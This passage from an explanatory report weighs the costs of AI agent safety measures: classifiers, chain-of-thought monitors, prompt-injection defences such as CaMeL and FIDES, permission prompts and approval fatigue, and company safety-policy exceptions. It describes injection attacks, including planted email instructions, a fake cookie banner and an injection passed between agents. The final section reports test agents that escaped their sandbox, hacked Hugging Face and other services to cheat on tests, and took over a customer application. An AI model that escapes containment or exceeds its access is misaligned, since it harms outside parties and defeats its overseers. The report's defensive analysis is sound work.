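The published figures are reasonably consistent. Raising 23.7% by half gives about 36%, and dividing that by the 40-fold total reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report gives 0.9%, close to the published 1%. The comparison isn't exact, because the 23.7% applies to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 1% to Claude Opus 4, and the same classifier adds a smaller percentage to the cost of a more expensive model.

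The improvement in refusals is less certain. Anthropic measured the 0.38-point increase in 5,000 conversations, so it represents only about 19 extra refusals, and it wasn't statistically significant. The 0.05% comes from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, during which the classifiers flagged exchanges without blocking them. The new rate is clearly low, but the 87% reduction Anthropic calculates from these two figures could be quite inaccurate.

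Anthropic's tests gave no sign that the cheaper final system is easier to defeat than the older design. Testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts on the final system, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the older one. One weakness is too few to measure the improvement precisely.

This strongly supports the view that engineers can reduce the cost of a safety measure to a level developers will accept. Monitors for agents may not become cheaper as quickly. A constitutional classifier looks for a narrow range of dangerous subjects, but an agent monitor has to judge actions such as deleting a file, which can be helpful or disastrous depending on what the user wanted. The monitor has to read much of the session to tell the difference, and Anthropic says it hasn't found a way to prompt Claude Code's monitor to judge consent better without losing more than it gains.

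### The monitorability tax

Some monitors also read the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitors that could read this reasoning detected misbehaviour much better than monitors that saw only actions and answers. Monitors that read the reasoning depend on the model writing down the thoughts that matter, and a company may have to give something up to ensure it does.

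OpenAI found that a small model that reasons at length can be about as capable as a larger one that reasons briefly, and that the small model is easier to monitor. A likely reason is that a larger model does more computing for each token and so can do more of its thinking without writing it down. But the small model has to produce so many more tokens that it uses more computing overall. OpenAI calls this extra computing a "monitorability tax". A company that doesn't want to use more computing can accept lower capability instead. It gives the small model the computing it would have used to make the large model reason for longer, and gets slightly worse results.

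To measure the tradeoff, OpenAI trained a series of models, the largest with roughly 100 times as much initial training as the smallest. It then gave them all the same reinforcement learning and compared them at equal levels of capability. OpenAI trained each model only once, and one was noticeably off the trend. The capability tests covered mathematics, science and programming, so the tradeoff could be different for an agent that books travel or answers email. OpenAI also left out how long each answer takes, and the delay could be a serious drawback for a model that writes much more.

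The monitorability tax is harder to reduce than the cost of a separate monitor because it affects which model a company deploys. A company can add a probe to a finished model without making it less capable. If it deploys a smaller model to make monitoring easier, every customer gets slower or slightly worse answers, including the many whose agents would never have misbehaved. OpenAI expects that companies may have to accept this tax as they use models for higher-stakes work. It later found that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

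A company can avoid part of the tax by asking the model follow-up questions after it has finished, such as whether it used a particular hint. In OpenAI's early tests, the models' reasoning while answering these questions often gave the monitor more useful information, especially when their original reasoning was brief. The company needs to ask only when something looks suspicious, so ordinary tasks cost no more.

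## What dual-model designs cost

A monitor can stop only the attacks it detects. Dual-model designs don't depend on detection, because they keep outsiders' text away from the model that chooses the agent's actions. But that model then has to plan without reading the emails, files and web pages that the task is about.

### From two models to CaMeL

Simon Willison proposed the dual-model design in April 2023. When the reading model, which has no tools, summarises an email, the planning model gets only a placeholder for the summary. The planning model can have the surrounding software display the summary or pass it on, but it never receives the text itself.

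Google DeepMind researchers later found a flaw in this design, which Willison (2025) acknowledges in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. Planted text can't control the planning model, but it can still corrupt the reading model's answer. If the user wants to send Bob a document, an attacker can make the reading model return the attacker's address as Bob's. The agent then follows the correct plan but sends the document to the attacker.

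DeepMind's own design, CaMeL (2025), deals with this by tracking where each piece of data came from. Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting.

1. The planning model sees the request and a description of the tools. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which fetches the email, asks the reading model for Bob's address, and sends a reminder there.
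2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and tags the email's contents. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*, the tags record where a value came from and who may read it.
3. The reading model extracts an address. The address inherits the email's tags, because it came from the email.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a policy. In Willison's example, the agent may write only to trusted recipients. If the address belongs to a known contact, the reminder goes out, and if not, the agent can ask the user.

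If the email also contains an instruction to delete the inbox, nothing happens, because the program has no step for deleting it and the reading model has no tools. The policy check stops a false address.

Somebody has to write these policies and keep them up to date. The CaMeL researchers acknowledge this burden and the risk that users will tire of approving exceptions. Willison is nervous about the burden because he still finds Amazon's cloud permissions confusing after two decades working on application security. He nevertheless prefers CaMeL to filters that catch 99% of attacks, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%.

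### The published cost

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: office work, banking, travel booking and workplace chat on Slack. To measure security, they pair each task with attackers' goals from the same setting. Debenedetti and colleagues began with 629 such pairs. A program checks whether the agent achieved the user's goal, the attacker's, or both.

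CaMeL's designers report in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) that their agent completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended one. It used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. If price follows tokens, the cost per completed task rises by a factor of about three:

(2.8 ÷ 0.77) ÷ (1 ÷ 0.84) ≈ 3.05

Nearly all of this increase comes from tokens, but the lost capability may cost more if a person has to finish the failed tasks. At the earlier example prices of $1 per attempt and $50 per task for a person, CaMeL would add an average of about $1.80 per task in tokens and $3.50 per task in human work, because it fails seven more tasks in every hundred.

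The bill may rise proportionally less than the token count. Extracting an address is easier than writing a program, so the reading model can be smaller and cheaper than the planning model. Willison adds that the reading model could run on the user's computer, which would keep private documents away from the company that supplies the planning model.

Developers can also avoid paying to run plans that are bound to fail. CaMeL checks a policy only when the program reaches the relevant action. Nikolaou and colleagues describe an agent that investigates a security alert at length and then tries to disconnect a computer from the network. If company policy requires approval and the program never asks for it, the earlier work is wasted. CaMeLoT, their extension of CaMeL, looks for such omissions before any tool runs and shows the planning model which path through the program breaks the rule, so that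 the model can repair the plan. CaMeLoT simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans. CaMeL must still check anything that depends on data the agent hasn't yet fetched.

### Why another test found 30%

A second measurement of CaMeL produced much worse results. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) ran CaMeL's published code on AgentDojo, where it completed 29.97% of tasks when there was no attack, compared with 63.54% for the undefended agent. CaMeL used 6.09 million tokens and the undefended agent used 0.82 million, so tokens per completed task rose almost sixteenfold.

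The two tests used the same 97 tasks but almost certainly different models. Wen and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Their undefended agent scored about 20 points lower than the CaMeL paper's, so the CaMeL test probably used a much more capable model.

Using a weak model hurts performance more under CaMeL than in an ordinary agent, because CaMeL's planning model has to write a working program before it has seen any results. An ordinary agent can call a tool, look at the result and correct its mistake. CaMeL's planner also needs to know the format of each tool's output beforehand, while an ordinary agent can learn it from the results. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that AgentDojo's tool descriptions omit these formats. They added the formats to every description, as CaMeL's designers had done, and consider this a modest job that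 a developer does once for each set of tools.

Differences in setup can change results substantially even when the model is the same. Progent, the defence that enforces policies on tool use, completed less than 30% of tasks on GPT-4o-mini when Wang and colleagues tested it. Wen and colleagues ran it on the same model and measured 63.42%. They were also comparing CaMeL with their own product, and researchers may put less effort into tuning a rival's system than its designers did.

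The 30% figure is therefore a warning to builders who plan to run CaMeL on a cheap model without much preparation. It doesn't refute the 77%, and neither number measures how much performance current models lose with CaMeL. The best evidence comes from Peters-Gill and colleagues, who tested five models on 112 industrial maintenance tasks that a lead agent divides among four specialists. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across all five models and 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The agents ran without any security policies, so the whole loss came from having to plan in advance. Better models reduce the loss, but on this harder work even the two strongest lost about twice the seven points reported in the original paper.

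Wen and colleagues' AgentSys gives up some certainty to avoid the loss. Its main agent hands each tool result to a temporary worker agent and specifies in advance which fields it will accept, such as a name and an email address. The main agent sees the completed fields before choosing its next step, so it can adapt its plan. On GPT-4o-mini, AgentSys completed 64.36% of the tasks, level with the undefended agent, and reduced the attack success rate from 30.66% to 0.78%. It used about four times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

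CaMeL blocked every attack in the same test. AgentSys can't guarantee that, because an attacker can hide an instruction in a field that accepts free text. When Wen and colleagues used a program that kept refining its attacks, 2.06% succeeded overall and 6.94% in the banking tasks. The builder of an office assistant might accept these rates to complete more tasks, but a bank probably wouldn't.

### FIDES and information-flow rules

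Microsoft's FIDES keeps the step-by-step planning of an ordinary agent but restricts what the agent may do after reading untrusted text. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how FIDES attaches two labels to every piece of data. One marks it as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result keeps the restrictions of every source. If Ann, Ben and Carl may read one file and Ben, Carl and Dana another, only Ben and Carl may read a summary of both. If either file is untrusted, so is the summary.

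The planning model's conversation has labels too. Once the model reads an untrusted email, the software treats all its later decisions as untrusted. Two rules then apply:

- The agent may take a consequential action, such as making a payment, only if the decision came from a trusted conversation.
- It may send data only to people who are allowed to read it.

These rules would soon leave an ordinary agent unable to act, since almost every task involves reading something. FIDES therefore hides untrusted results behind placeholders, as Willison proposed. The planning model can open a placeholder if necessary, but then loses access to consequential actions. It can also send the reading model a narrow question, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. A yes-or-no answer is unlikely to contain an attack, so a policy can allow the agent to act on it.

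Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table gives the share of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| All 97 tasks | 82% | 41% | 52% |

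FIDES recovers some of the capability lost to the rules, but its task completion rate is still 30 points lower than the unprotected agent's. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites the FIDES and CaMeL results as evidence of a loss of up to 30%. Most of this later paper's authors also worked on the FIDES paper.

The rules account for less than a third of that loss. With the rules switched off, FIDES completed 61% of the tasks, so about 21 of the 30 points were lost without any rule blocking anything. Costa and colleagues found that GPT-4o often confused the names of placeholders or called tools it didn't need. A stronger model makes fewer of these mistakes. With o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. The remaining nine points are harder to recover because the rules are working as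 intended.

### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

Many of the blocked tasks require the agent to follow somebody else's instructions. In several of the banking tasks, for example, it has to follow instructions in a file. The software treats a genuine bill and a forged one as equally untrusted, so it blocks both payments. Costa and colleagues classify 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as depending on untrusted data in ways like this. The share is over 40% in banking and Slack but only 5% in office work. An agent that mainly handles customers' requests could therefore lose far more capability than the overall score suggests.

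CaMeL can also fail when no policy blocks an action, because its program can't add a step in response to a surprising result. It can only choose between branches that the planning model wrote in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues traced most of the failed tasks to this limitation. In several cases, a specialist agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for something similar. The program had no instruction to check, so it continued. A benchmark counts that as a failure, but a real user might accept the answer without noticing the substitution.

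Planning in advance is hardest for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planning model can't see the screen, so it has to write a program that can handle cookie banners, missing windows and clicks that do nothing. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, made this work by telling the planner to write programs that check the screen before each action. These programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and fewer than four branches for CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo.

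The protected agent's reported performance was up to 57% of a leading model's. Of the 109 automatically graded tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without protection, the protected agent completed 62, or 57%, within five attempts, but only 31, or 28%, on the first. A developer who wants the higher rate has to pay for the extra attempts and find a way to tell which one succeeded. The comparison also favors the protected agent, because the unprotected one could take only 15 steps. Claude's published score on the whole benchmark rises from 37.7% with 15 steps to 58.1% with 50.

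The CaMeL-based agent was cheaper to run than a FIDES-based version because it planned only once. It used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent, while the FIDES-based version used 29.6 times as many. The FIDES-based version called the planning model again at every step and had it reread the whole history.

Users of such an agent also get weaker security for their money. Foerster and colleagues placed a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement. The agent's program included a reasonable step to close any cookie banner, so the agent clicked the fake one and went to the attacker's site. The system can check an instruction to email a stranger against a policy, but it can't check a click without knowing what is under the pointer. The researchers tried cross-checking the screen with other models, but strict checks raised many false alarms and narrow ones missed attacks.

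CaMeL has another gap when agents work in teams. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a team of three CaMeL-protected agents to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. An instruction planted in the applicant database passed through the first two agents as harmless data. The lead agent then included it in a message to the third, which treated the whole message as a trusted request and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Sending instructions and data through separate channels closed this gap, but lowered completion on the maintenance tasks by a further 3.2 points on average, or 0.85 points for the two strongest models.

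The benefit of these designs is becoming harder for developers to see as models improve. Without CaMeL, on a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, 36.1% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5, and none of 949 against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against taking the last result as a reason to go without CaMeL, because the benchmark's attacks don't adapt to the model, and a large public competition found attacks that worked on every leading model it tested. Developers may still see no reason to give up completed tasks, because they can see the lost tasks every day and may never face the attacks that CaMeL would prevent.

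### Counting the approvals saved

These designs look better if people would otherwise have to supervise the agent. For example, GitHub Copilot Chat, a coding assistant, can read files on its own in Microsoft's code editor but asks the user before using other tools. Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier studies unfairly compared the number of tasks a protected agent completed without human help with an undefended agent's total, ignoring the approvals the undefended agent needs in practice.

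They propose two measures of autonomy: the total number of human approvals an agent needs on the tasks it completes, and the share of tasks it completes with no more than *k* approvals each. At *k* = 0, the second measure counts only tasks completed without any approvals, and with no limit on *k* it is the ordinary completion rate.

They also built Prudentia, a version of FIDES that gives the planning model the rules so that it can avoid breaking them. On AgentDojo with o3-mini, a small reasoning model, the four agents compared as follows.

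| Agent | Approvals needed | Tasks completed without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Ordinary agent that asks only when a rule fails | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

Reducing human approvals can save more money than the extra tokens cost. An approval that takes 30 seconds of a $60-an-hour employee's time costs 50 cents. FIDES needs 29 fewer approvals than the first agent over the 97 tasks, which saves about 15 cents per task. If a design tripled a model bill of five cents per task, it would add ten cents per task.

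Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a document instead of approving each action. If an email lists ten jobs for the agent, the user can read it once and declare it trustworthy. This replaces ten approvals with one, but it makes a mistake more serious, because the agent would then fully trust any planted instruction the user overlooked.

People who have turned off permission prompts would have no approvals to save, and FIDES would block some of their tasks. The experiment also assumes that a human reviewer approves every legitimate action and stops every attack, which makes the agents that ask most often look safer than they would be with a tired reviewer. Kolluri and colleagues also point out that the rules replace approvals only as a defence against attacks. An agent that misunderstands a trusted request can delete the wrong file without breaking either rule.

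In one test of Prudentia, protection increased the number of completed tasks. Agents had to comment on a post or upvote it on simulated websites that contained planted instructions. With o3-mini, the ordinary agent completed 25% of the tasks on a copy of the discussion site Reddit, while Prudentia completed 58.3% and needed no approvals. Prudentia did better because its planning model never saw the planted text, which kept distracting the ordinary agent. The tasks were very simple and the agents were under constant attack, so the gain would be smaller, or absent, in ordinary use.

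### Giving up general-purpose ability on purpose

A builder can avoid much of this expense by making an agent that does less. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that general-purpose agents built on current kinds of language models can offer reliable safety guarantees. They recommend giving the agent a narrower job and designing it so that untrusted text it reads can't trigger a harmful action. Their six design patterns limit the agent's flexibility to different degrees.

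| Pattern | How the agent works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Any task that isn't on the list |
| Plan, then execute | Fixes its list of actions before reading anything | Changing course halfway |
| Map-reduce | Examines each document separately and returns a simple answer, such as yes or no | Free-form comparison between documents |
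| Dual model | Handles untrusted text through placeholders | Plans that depend on the hidden text |
| Code, then execute | Writes a complete program first, as CaMeL does | Steps that the program didn't anticipate |
| Context minimisation | Deletes the user's message before composing the reply | Details of the request that the reply might need |

An agent might search a folder for this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. If a single model reads every file, instructions in one malicious file can make it send other documents to an attacker. With map-reduce, a separate model examines each file and reports only whether it is an invoice. At worst, the agent then emails the malicious file to the accounts department, which the attacker could also have achieved by writing a fake invoice.

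The builder of that agent loses almost nothing, because customers bought it only to collect invoices. The builder of a customer service agent that can only look up an order or direct people to the right settings page loses similarly little. Such builders may adopt the strictest patterns even if they are willing to give up very little for safety. An AI company that sells a general assistant can't do the same, because its customers pay for it to handle requests that nobody planned for.

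Coding agents are among those that lose more under a dual-model design. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues examined ten kinds of agent and found only the dual-model pattern suitable for software engineering. A coding agent constantly reads documentation, error messages and other people's code to decide what to do next, and a planner kept away from untrusted text is worst at this kind of work.

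## How people respond to permission prompts

Programmers who find dual-model designs too restrictive can let a coding agent read anything but require their approval before it acts. Approval takes almost no computing and blocks nothing the user wants, but it requires attention. How carefully people answer permission prompts and how soon they turn them off is evidence of how much attention they will give up for safety. People who answer many similar prompts tend to stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue.

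### What Claude Code users approve

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, up from the 93% it reported in March. A high rate doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of prompts if one in a hundred were dangerous. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands but suspects that many users approve them by reflex.

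The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them for approval. A plan describes how the agent intends to do the work, so a user who rejects one is often asking for a better approach rather than preventing an accident. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found similar priorities among 203 programmers who use coding agents. While 65% of the programmers said they step in when the agent misunderstands the task, only 34% said they do so when it is about to run a risky or destructive command. This difference may just reflect that agents misunderstand tasks more often than they attempt something destructive.

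Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. Besides the 25% of interactive sessions that start with checks bypassed, Anthropic reports two figures:

- 62% of users have bypassed the checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. One click is enough to put someone in this group.
- 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing permission for shell commands by June 2026. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

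Some of these permissions are broader than they look. Anthropic found that 5% of them allow any shell command, and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python. The second kind is almost as permissive as the first, because a Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger. A user who only wanted to stop being asked to approve a test script may not realise this.

The security company UpGuard (2026) found similar permissions in 18,470 Claude Code settings files that programmers had published on GitHub. Of these files, 22.2% let the agent delete anything without asking and 14.5% let it run any Python program, while only 1.1% contained a rule forbidding something. Programmers normally keep these files private, so the sample may overrepresent careless programmers. The software also influences the result, because Claude Code offers to save a permission covering similar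 commands when a user keeps approving them, but users have to think of prohibitions themselves.

### Whether people catch a dangerous command

To test how well people review permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never actually ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to Claude Code's monitor.

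| | Monitor blocked | Monitor allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 (11%) | 1,053 |

Using both the testers and the monitor would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, barely more than the monitor alone. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the monitor's rate stayed level. Approval fatigue is the most likely reason for the decline, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

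The sample is large enough that chance could move the 13.6% by only about two points either way, so the artificial setting matters more. The testers had no files or customers of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful, though knowing they were being evaluated may have had the opposite effect. Anthropic was also testing its own product, with commands it describes as clearly dangerous. The monitor did somewhat worse on real overeager actions, missing 17% of them in an earlier test. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so the experiment compares them with the monitor only on dangerous ones.

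People did better in two independent experiments. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Some of the agent's actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond its task. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers judge an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. The table shows the results for participants who saw ordinary prompts for every action.

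| Experiment | Unwanted actions shown | Share people blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One per coding session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 6 of 12 requests | 45% |
| Yan | 7 of 18 actions | 59.6% |

Participants in the independent experiments did nothing but judge requests, many of which were bad. Anthropic's testers were trying to finish a coding task when a single dangerous command appeared. Ordinary work is more like Anthropic's test in this respect, and dangerous commands are probably even rarer. But programmers protecting their own code have more reason to read the prompt, so the true figure could be well above 13.6%.

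Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. The model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the monitor. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users choose the mode. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an engineer at the software company Gusto describes switching to manual approval for work on live infrastructure. If others do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents even if people review prompts well.

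### What a careful look costs

Better prompts help people notice danger, but they take longer to read. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and asks to send it. An ordinary prompt shows an approved recipient and a harmless file name. Their improved prompt also quotes the user's original restriction and describes what went into the file.

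With the improved prompt, people approved 24.2% of the unsafe requests instead of 55%. They also took longer to decide (a median of 33.2 seconds instead of 16.3) and approved fewer legitimate requests (85.8% instead of 91.7%). A plain chronological log of the facts in the improved prompt reduced unsafe approvals to 32.5%, so much of the benefit came from the extra information.

Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on how often prompts are unsafe. For a programmer who earns $60 an hour, 17 more seconds cost about 28 cents per prompt. Preventing one unsafe approval then costs about $9 if one prompt in ten is unsafe, but about $900 if one in a thousand is, even assuming the programmer stays alert throughout. Skimming prompts may be sensible in a project with good backups, but it would be reckless with a company's live database.

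In Yan's study, people who decided in advance what an agent may do saw fewer prompts than people who reviewed every action (10.9 instead of 18), but they also blocked less overreach, only about 40%. They set each of four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting something, to "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, which sent most of the decisions back to them, and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. They saved little or no time once the setup was included. Yan had added participants to this group after the random assignment, so the comparison is less secure than a fully randomised one. The group felt as much in control as the others did, so a builder can't rely on users to notice that their own supervision is weak.

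### Why the monitor became the default

Anthropic stopped asking for approval by default because it concluded from its tests that the monitor was at least as safe as a typical user clicking through prompts, and because it wanted agents to work for longer without interruption. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that a user who must approve every command can't start a large task and walk away. According to Vorwerck, who writes for Anthropic, Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default.

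The new default took effect on August 14, 2026, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. A default reaches people who would never have looked for the setting, but it has less effect on those who had already chosen to skip checks. Users who had set a different default keep it unless they choose to switch, which they may be asked about once. Anthropic published its figures a week before the change, so they don't show how many people kept the monitor on.

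The change may also encourage people to watch their agents less. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro told Vorwerck about running three or four sessions in parallel and leaving one agent to work from 10 p.m. until 5 a.m. In the experiment, testers missed 86.4% of dangerous commands and the monitor missed 11%. If those rates held in practice, an agent would have to attempt about eight times as many dangerous commands under the monitor for the same number to get through. Longer sessions could therefore cancel much of the improvement, which would be the risk compensation that pessimists expect.

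### The claim of 25% more output

Anthropic says that people who use the monitor on its team and enterprise plans submit about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a codebase. If the monitor caused this difference, it would increase output as well as provide protection. But Anthropic doesn't explain how it made the comparison, and the people who adopted the monitor probably already differed from those who didn't.

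Suppose frequent users submit ten pull requests a month and occasional users submit five, whichever mode they use. If 75% of the adopters and 40% of the others are frequent users, the adopters average 8.75 pull requests a month and the others average 7. The adopters submit 25% more even though the monitor has no effect.

Groups of users may well differ in how much autonomy they give agents. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users did so more often. Wu and colleagues found that differences between programmers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave their agents, while the type of work explained 2.1%.

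Some of the 25% is probably real, at least for users who hadn't already bypassed the prompts, because an agent that doesn't have to wait for approval can keep working overnight. But pull requests are an imperfect measure of useful work. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of programmers had noticed code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain as they used agents. Anthropic could test its claim by comparing each user's output before and after the default changed, or by changing the default for randomly chosen teams first.

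### Agents run with full access

OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people control through messaging apps, spread quickly in early 2026. OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* explains that sandboxing is off by default and that commands run on the user's machine without asking for approval. Other OpenClaw documentation calls the lack of prompts "intentional UX" (a deliberate user-experience choice) and assumes that one trusted person controls the agent.

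Many people didn't keep to those conditions. *ASTELD* (2026), a framework for classifying agents, cites checks from late March that found about 500,000 copies of OpenClaw reachable from the internet. Attackers could have taken over more than 15,000 of them through known flaws. These counts may include abandoned installations, so the number of active users could be much smaller.

*AgentWorm* (2026) examined a sample of 36 users' configuration backups on GitHub and found that none had the sandbox or command limits switched on, though 29 had authentication set up. OpenClaw's defaults may explain the difference, because it rejects connections from other machines until the user sets up authentication but works normally without a sandbox.

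OpenClaw's popularity shows that many people will use a useful agent despite its lack of protection, though not that they considered the protections and rejected them. OpenClaw's suggested starting settings are strict. They switch off automation, file access and commands, which removes much of the reason for having the agent. Users can then restore tools one at a time, but that takes the kind of setup work that already discourages people from using sandboxes.

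### Safety or interruption

On balance, people object more to interruption and setup than to safety itself. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. One interviewee complained that an agent is no longer faster if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". A third of those who answered the questions about permissions said they had become less careful over time, and a fifth approved requests by default. But 82.2% were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment, and majorities said they would never give an agent sensitive data or full administrator access.

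Some programmers have tried to get protection without the prompts. Before Claude Code had a monitor, the Nuro engineer built a prototype that approved about 90% of actions automatically and sent the sensitive ones to a person on Slack. Nuro's engineers hated the prompts, but the company considered skipping them too dangerous. Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article, so they may be unusually enthusiastic. Wu and colleagues' broader survey found similar preferences. When they asked programmers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the answers described agents with firm limits, visible actions or reversible effects.

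People are less careful in practice than these preferences suggest. In the same survey, 64% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed the agent's code. Among programmers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users could both hear of more incidents and approve more actions. Programmers who worried more about the risks didn't use more safeguards.

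Some of these people know that they are taking a risk. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents misusing files, found that automatic approval by users contributed to 80 of them. The paper attributes this choice to the hundreds of prompts users would otherwise have to answer in a session. Other users may not understand what they have allowed. A programmer who would never give an agent a password file may still let it run any Python program, including one that reads that file.

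These findings are about attention, which is only one of the burdens of safety measures. Claude Code's monitor requires very little of its users, so people who leave it on might still refuse a design like CaMeL, which completes fewer tasks and uses far more tokens.

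## What leading AI companies have given up for safety

A programmer who switches off an AI agent's monitor mostly endangers their own files or their employer's. An AI company's model could do far more damage, so the company has to decide how much research time and revenue to give up before training or selling it. The leading companies promised to make such sacrifices well before they had to make any, but they left themselves exceptions in case a rival didn't do the same.

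### Promises with an exception for rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic have published policies that base a model's safeguards on how dangerous its abilities are. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, requires safeguards during development, not just before release, if a model reaches the "Critical" level. A rule like this commits a company to safeguards before anyone knows how much they will cost.

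The April 2025 version of the framework allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, conclude that lowering its requirements won't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the decision. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

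The 2024 and 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause. Anthropic reasoned that if a competitor was already exposing the world to some danger, its own model would add little to it. In that case, it promised to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate. In February 2026, Anthropic went further and dropped its unilateral commitment to stop training if its safeguards weren't ready. Google's Frontier Safety Framework presented some of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry because they would achieve little if only one company adopted them.

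Under these exceptions, how much a company gives up for safety depends on what its least careful rival does. OpenAI's requirement to stay stricter than the rival limits this effect. If two companies had the same requirement, neither could drop below the other, so they couldn't lower each other's standards. But a company without the requirement could still lead the rest to lower their standards to just above its own.

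In May 2026 OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how it meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its separate Preparedness Framework still covers the practices that go beyond the law. Competition could weaken only those practices, because a company can't waive its legal obligations in response to a rival.

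### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with fewer safeguards than it gives the models it sells. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models, acting as agents, escaped their isolated test environment and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were mainly trying to cheat on test questions, many of which no OpenAI model had solved. One agent also took control of a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform for AI. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents hacked four services besides Hugging Face.

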